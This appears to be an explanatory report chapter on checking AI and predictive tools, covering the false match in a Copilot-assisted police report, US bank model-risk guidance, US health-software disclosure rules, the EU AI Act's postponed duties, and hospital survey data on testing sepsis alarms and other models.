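A person checking the report would have caught the false match if they had looked for an independent record of it. Reading the sentence carefully would not have been enough, since the silver commander and those who approved the report had presumably read it. Asking Copilot again would have been little better, because it could have repeated the mistake.

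A declaration of AI use could have shown someone where to look for the error, but would not have caught it by itself. The declaration should be attached to each claim, because a general note that AI had helped with the report would have been too vague. People may still not declare AI use if the tool was unauthorised or if they think they did a normal search. If the staff member had declared the search, Guildford could have given MPs a correct answer sooner, which is a good reason for the rule even when it prevents no errors.

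The value of quality checks depends on how many claims the checker examines. Suppose the report contained 40 factual claims, eight of them wrong, and a reviewer checked 10 chosen at random. The reviewer would have a 25% chance of picking the West Ham match, but about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight errors. A single error should be enough to send the whole report back.

All three measures apply only to AI-assisted work, so if nobody declares the use of AI, reviewers won't know that extra checks are due. Even with an honest declaration, a reviewer who checked only the AI's contribution could have removed the West Ham match and left most of the exaggerations about Amsterdam. The force would have done better to follow its existing procedure and send the whole report through its intelligence unit, with instructions to trace every claim to its source, whether it came from a person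 or an AI.

The group could have been a last check. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group might place on it, but did not get a list of sources that members could have used to test it. New national guidance may help chairs insist on such a list. *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update* (Crabb, 2026) lists a revised role and a new training course for chairs among the planned changes. The guidance was due in September 2026, and the inspectorate has asked for a version that covers AI by the end of the year.

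## Rules that require disclosure and testing, and how many hospitals test

After the false football match in Birmingham, English inspectors recommended that people declare their use of AI and verify what it produces. Regulators in other fields had already set expectations for prediction tools. In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on testing models. Since January 2025, a US health agency has required software vendors to disclose facts about their predictive tools. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on organisations that use or sell high-risk AI systems.

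During 2026, regulators and lawmakers loosened, repealed or postponed much of all three sets of rules. None of the three now requires an organisation to test a purchased tool on its own cases.

| | US bank guidance | US health-software rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The bank that uses a model | The vendor of certified records software | Sellers and users of high-risk systems |
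| Main demands | A list of models, independent testing, monitoring | 31 facts about each predictive tool, and risk management by the vendor | Human oversight, monitoring, stored logs, trained staff |
| Testing against the user's own outcomes | Recommended | Not required | Not explicitly required |
| Status in early December 2026 | Replaced in April by guidance that regulators do not enforce | Both demands end on 28 December | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

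### How US regulators asked banks to test models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, covered all of these uses. The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The two regulators were concerned with misuse as well as error, since even an accurate model can do harm if a bank uses it for something it was not designed for. They asked each bank to:

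1. Keep a list of all models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned tests.
2. Have people who neither built the model nor use it test it before its first use, and review it at least once a year.
3. Give risk staff the authority to restrict a model's use.
4. Monitor whether the inputs are still accurate and whether customers, products or markets have changed.
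5. Compare predictions with what happened, including over a period that the developers did not use to build the model.
6. Record why staff override the model and how those overrides turn out.

The regulators called the principle behind these steps "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. A tester whose bonus depends on a product launch lacks the right incentive, and one who cannot follow the statistics lacks competence. In Flint, the people who built the pipe model understood it well and wanted the city to use it, but they had no influence over the firm that stopped using it.

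Users of a model can also challenge it, but the regulators warned that users are less likely to question a result that suits them. West Midlands Police accepted a series of errors that all supported their recommendation. An independent tester has less reason to prefer one answer than a user does.

The fifth step requires more than many vendors' tests provide. Developers often hold back part of their data to test a model, but the regulators did not accept this in place of a later comparison with real outcomes. Held-out data can have the same skew as the training data, as happened in Flint.

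The regulators took a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that a model needed revision. Banks can check the overrides that led to a loan but not those that led to a rejection, which is the same selective-labels problem that Allegheny County has.

### Models that a bank buys

The regulators applied the same principles to models that banks bought from vendors, and accepted that a vendor might keep its code secret. They expected the vendor to show how it had developed and tested the product and to state its limitations. The bank would then check the model from outside. It could change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs changed sensibly, compare the model with another one, and measure its predictions against the bank's own outcomes. Banks also needed a plan in case the vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract.

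The guidance divides the work among three groups, an arrangement now common in finance as the "three lines of defence". For a hospital's sepsis alarm, it might work like this:

| Line | In a bank | For a sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| First | The business unit that uses the model and answers for its results | Ward and emergency department leaders |
| Second | Risk staff who run independent testing and can limit the model's use | A testing group that does not report to those leaders |
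| Third | Internal auditors who check that the other two do their jobs | Auditors who check that tests happened and that someone acted on them |

The auditors look for missed reviews, models left off the list, and problems that testers found but nobody fixed. They do not repeat the tests.

### The new bank guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 text on 17 April. It keeps most of the principles but is less demanding of banks.

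| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Who tests | Generally people separate from developers and users | Experts with enough independence to stay objective |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No equivalent passage |
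| Comparison with outcomes | Included | Included |
| Bought-in models | The bank validates its own use of them | The bank or an outside party validates them |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Independent experts should still have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

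Leaving out overrides seems a mistake, because tracking them is one of the easiest ways to learn about a tool that nobody can inspect. A bank can still track them, but under the new guidance its risk staff have one less argument for doing so.

The exclusion of generative AI, which includes the language models that write summaries, drew more criticism. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that bankers must answer many questions about AI themselves, especially about agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology was changing too fast for fixed guidance and that banks' other legal duties still apply. The agencies told banks to choose suitable controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

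In autumn 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of generative AI and agents (OCC, 2026). It uses the US government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the damage a system could do, not to how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only helps staff draft documents. This principle is better than the April guidance's because that guidance excludes simple rule-based software altogether. But examiners don't have to use the framework, and it gives banks no fixed list of tests to pass.

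Smaller banks may hear more from state examiners. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Cost and box-ticking

Banks had long complained about the burden of the old guidance. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the federal government to balance controls on model risk against the benefits of using AI, and to improve regulatory staff's knowledge of AI. Its members would clearly benefit from lighter rules, but independent testing does take skilled people. If a full review takes one person three weeks, a bank with 100 models needs six or seven people to review each model once a year. Regulators had already accepted part of the complaint. The OCC's *Model Risk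 Management* (2026) refers to an earlier notice that told community banks they did not have to validate their models every year.

According to the opinion article in American Banker, the old guidance was meant to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. Flint's year without its pipe model is an example of the second risk. Testing rules can cause the same harm if they make a useful tool too expensive to adopt. The 2011 text allowed for this by tying the amount of testing to how much damage a model could do, though that does little to reassure a bank that expects a strict examiner.

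Thorough paperwork can also hide a weak review. The 2011 guidance suggests a way to spot one, which is to look for cases where testing changed a model or how the bank used it. If a hospital's committee has reviewed 40 tools and never changed a threshold, restricted a use or rejected a product, the tools may all have been excellent, but the hospital should check whether the committee has the power to restrict or reject tools.

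Neither version cites a comparison showing that banks with independent testing made fewer harmful errors. The regulators drew on their own experience and on what banks told them. Other organisations have good reasons to copy the method, but should not treat it as proven.

### What health-software vendors had to disclose

Hospitals need federally certified records software to take part in some Medicare programmes. A federal rule called HTI-1 added requirements for predictive tools, such as sepsis alarms, to that certification. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

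Since January 2025, vendors have had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each such tool, in what the industry often calls a model card. These include:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what it is for, and what it should not be used for
- which data the developer used to train and test it
- how well it performs and how the developer validated it
- its known risks, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it

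The information had to be in plain language, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), and users had to be able to see it on screen or through a link. Vendors also had to apply risk management to their tools. However, a vendor did not have to supply this information for another company's tool that a hospital had added itself, even if the tool used data from the vendor's records system. This exemption left a large gap, because about half of hospitals that use predictive AI have third-party tools.

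The rule did not require hospitals to read model cards or test tools. The cards would also have contained the vendor's own account of a tool's performance, and the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm performed worse at Michigan than Epic had reported.

A good card could still have helped the Michigan team know what to look for. If it had disclosed that the alarm was trained on billing codes and used antibiotic orders as an input, a hospital could have suspected before buying the alarm that its predictions partly reflected what doctors already knew.

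### Why the agency removed the model card

The agency in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), later proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would end both requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* says that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation. ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a physician's website, the requirements end on 28 December. Records software must still be able to support predictive tools.

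ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal rules against discrimination should address the safety of algorithms. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also expects lower barriers to bring more competing products and give hospitals more choice. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 certification criteria, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

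Clinicians were probably the wrong people to count. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee tools. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) had itself required software to let a limited set of users decide which tools to switch on. A six-person AI committee at a hospital with 2,000 clinicians could read every card before a purchase, and the figures would still show that almost nobody opened them.

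ONC's point about other regulators is also weaker than it sounds. Nonalgorithmic notes that many predictive tools inside records software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Only the rules against discrimination remain for those tools, and a tool that performs equally badly for every group may not violate them.

### What a hospital now has to ask for

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a tool. A hospital with little bargaining power could start with the facts that it cannot find out by testing:

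| What the hospital needs to know | Can it find out by testing? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate the tool is on its own patients | Yes | The right to store scores and match them to outcomes |
| Which recorded outcome the tool learned to predict | No | The exact definition |
| Which patients the training data covered | No | Places, years and any groups left out |
| Whether the tool uses doctors' own orders as inputs | Partly, from the timing of scores | A list of inputs |
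| When the vendor changes the tool | Sometimes, from a sudden shift in scores | Notice of each change, with time for a silent run |
| Who paid for the tool | No | Funding sources, and any payment tied to its outputs |

The last row can matter a great deal. Medicare is running a six-state pilot called WISeR, in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

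In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. The AI may not have been wrong in all 22 cases, since a cautious system may leave doubtful requests for a person to decide. Calculating this figure requires a record of both decisions, which a hospital can keep for its own tools without the vendor's help.

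### Europe's postponed duties

The EU AI Act goes further than the US health rule because it also covers organisations that use a tool. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for emergency patient triage and for monitoring workers' behaviour. Three of the Act's articles matter most to a safety team.

Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires sellers and users of any AI system to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. It does not specify a course, test or number of hours. The Pakistani trial, in which doctors still followed planted errors after a 20-hour course, suggests that general training alone would do little to stop people following wrong outputs.

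Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires sellers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act also lists automation bias as a danger they should be aware of.

Article 26 sets out what an organisation using a high-risk system must do:

- follow the seller's instructions and monitor how the system works
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
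- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- stop using the system and report it if there is reason to think it poses a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work

The Act's requirement for authority resembles the influence that US bank regulators asked for. The Act does not explicitly require users to measure error rates on their own cases, and six months of logs may be too short for users who want to do so. Allegheny County's tool predicts removals within two years, and an employer may wait much longer for enough injuries to measure an error rate. A safety team should therefore keep its scores until it knows the outcomes, as far as privacy law allows.

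The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as triage, and the later one to AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's original proposal would also have replaced the literacy duty in Article 4 with a task for governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, so organisations should check the amended article before relying on the 2024 wording.

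### How many hospitals test their tools

Many US hospitals test predictive tools without any rule requiring it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

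*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), compared that survey with the next one. The share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The 2023 figure differs slightly from Nong's, probably because the two teams handled the answers differently. The table covers only hospitals that used predictive AI.

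| What hospitals reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested only some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested only some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored or evaluated all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored or evaluated only some or a few after launch | not asked | 20% |

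The share that tested at least one model hardly changed, rising from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The progress seems to have come mainly from hospitals that already tested some models and began to test more. Monitoring after launch was less common than testing for accuracy, even though the surge in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 shows how quickly a tool's behaviour can change.

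Out of every 100 hospitals in 2024, about 71 used predictive AI, 50 had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 41 monitored all or most of them after launch. The other 30 or so that used it either did not monitor most of their models or did not know whether anyone did.

Both surveys took place before vendors had to disclose anything, so they cannot show whether the model cards led to more testing. The disclosure requirement will end less than two years after it began.

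### Which hospitals test least

Chang and colleagues found that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI, and found a similar pattern for testing.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Rural | 56% |
| Urban | 81% |
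| Records software from the market leader | 90% |
| Records software from another vendor | 50% |

Testing was more common in hospitals that were larger, urban, part of a system, or using the leading vendor's software. It was less common in critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital. Nong and colleagues also found more testing in hospitals that had high operating margins and in those that had developed their own models.

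The surveys do not explain these differences, but money and staff are likely reasons. A hospital that can build a model employs people who can test one. A small hospital usually buys its tools, and 80% of hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their records vendor. The hospitals with the fewest people to test a tool therefore depend most on the vendor's claims. They also have the least power to demand a disclosure clause now that the federal requirement is ending.

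Small hospitals also have too few cases. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year, including emergency visits, would see about 66 sepsis cases a year if it recorded sepsis as often as Tufts Medicine did, in 3.3% of stays. It would need about three years to collect the 200 cases that statisticians suggest for a precise calibration curve, and by then the vendor might have released a new version.

### What a survey answer leaves out

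A hospital that reports testing "most" of its models may not have tested its most important one. The survey counted tools for billing and scheduling as well as tools that predict a patient's decline. If two hospitals each tested nine of their ten models, both would report testing "most", even if one skipped a tool that predicts missed appointments and the other skipped its sepsis alarm.

The brief also does not report what the tests found or whether anyone acted on the results. A hospital's test may have been a six-month silent trial or a review of a few dozen past cases. Several hospitals in one system might report the same central test, which may not reveal a problem at one of them.

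The survey went to the person who knew most about a hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy testing, 21% about bias testing and 18% about monitoring. Only about 3% to 5% appear to have said that their hospital did none of these things. If the person in charge of the technology does not know whether anyone tests it, the hospital probably lacks the kind of complete list of models and tests that US bank regulators asked banks to keep in 2011.

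The response rate fell from 58% to 51% between the two surveys. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in hospital size, ownership and location, but the weighting cannot correct for the possibility that hospitals with a good testing programme were more willing to reply.

Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. A dedicated committee or task force was the most common (66%), followed by department leaders (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this with the three lines of defence in finance, but the resemblance is limited because several groups can share a task without any of them being independent. For example, department leaders who chose a tool may also sit on the committee that reviews it. The brief's list of accountable groups does not include internal auditors. Shared responsibility can also lead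 each group to assume that another has done the test.

Researchers could learn more by surveying hospitals about one important tool, such as the sepsis alarm. They could ask when the hospital last tested the alarm, how many sepsis cases the test included, what the sensitivity and PPV were, and what changed as a result. A hospital that had never tested the alarm could not easily answer these questions with a vague yes.

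### Sharing the work among small organisations

Small hospitals can solve much of the problem by testing together. Twenty hospitals like the one above would together see about 1,300 sepsis cases a year and reach 200 in about eight weeks. Bank regulators have long allowed outside parties to validate banks' models. The 2011 guidance adds two useful conditions: a written agreement on the work, and someone inside the bank who can understand and question the results.

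A regional group could work like this:

1. The hospitals agree on one definition of the harm and one set of rules for counting alerts, and record which version of the tool each of them uses.
2. Each hospital runs the same analysis on its own records and sends the group only totals, such as the number of patients with and without sepsis in each range of scores. The group can calculate sensitivity, PPV and an approximate AUROC from these without seeing any patient's record.
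3. An analyst with no stake in the product combines the totals, perhaps from a university or a large hospital nearby.
4. The group reports each hospital's result beside the combined one.
5. Each hospital names a person who can change the threshold or switch the tool off.

The fourth step is essential because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the alarm catches 60% of sepsis cases at 19 of the hospitals but only 30% at the twentieth. With equal numbers of cases, the combined sensitivity would still look fine at 58.5%. The failing hospital could detect the problem from its own figures within a year. If the alarm caught 20 of its 66 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 42%, well below the combined figure. A small hospital can therefore use its own data to find a large fault in the tool, even though it cannot measure the tool's accuracy precisely.

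The group should not set one threshold for all its members, because they may need different ones, as the four health systems did with version 2 of Epic's sepsis alarm.

Members could also negotiate with vendors together and ask for the facts that the federal rule will no longer require. Small employers could try a similar arrangement through their workers' compensation insurer, which already holds claims from many firms. The insurer could compare a tool's predictions with far more injuries than any one employer would see, but it would still miss the injuries that workers never report.
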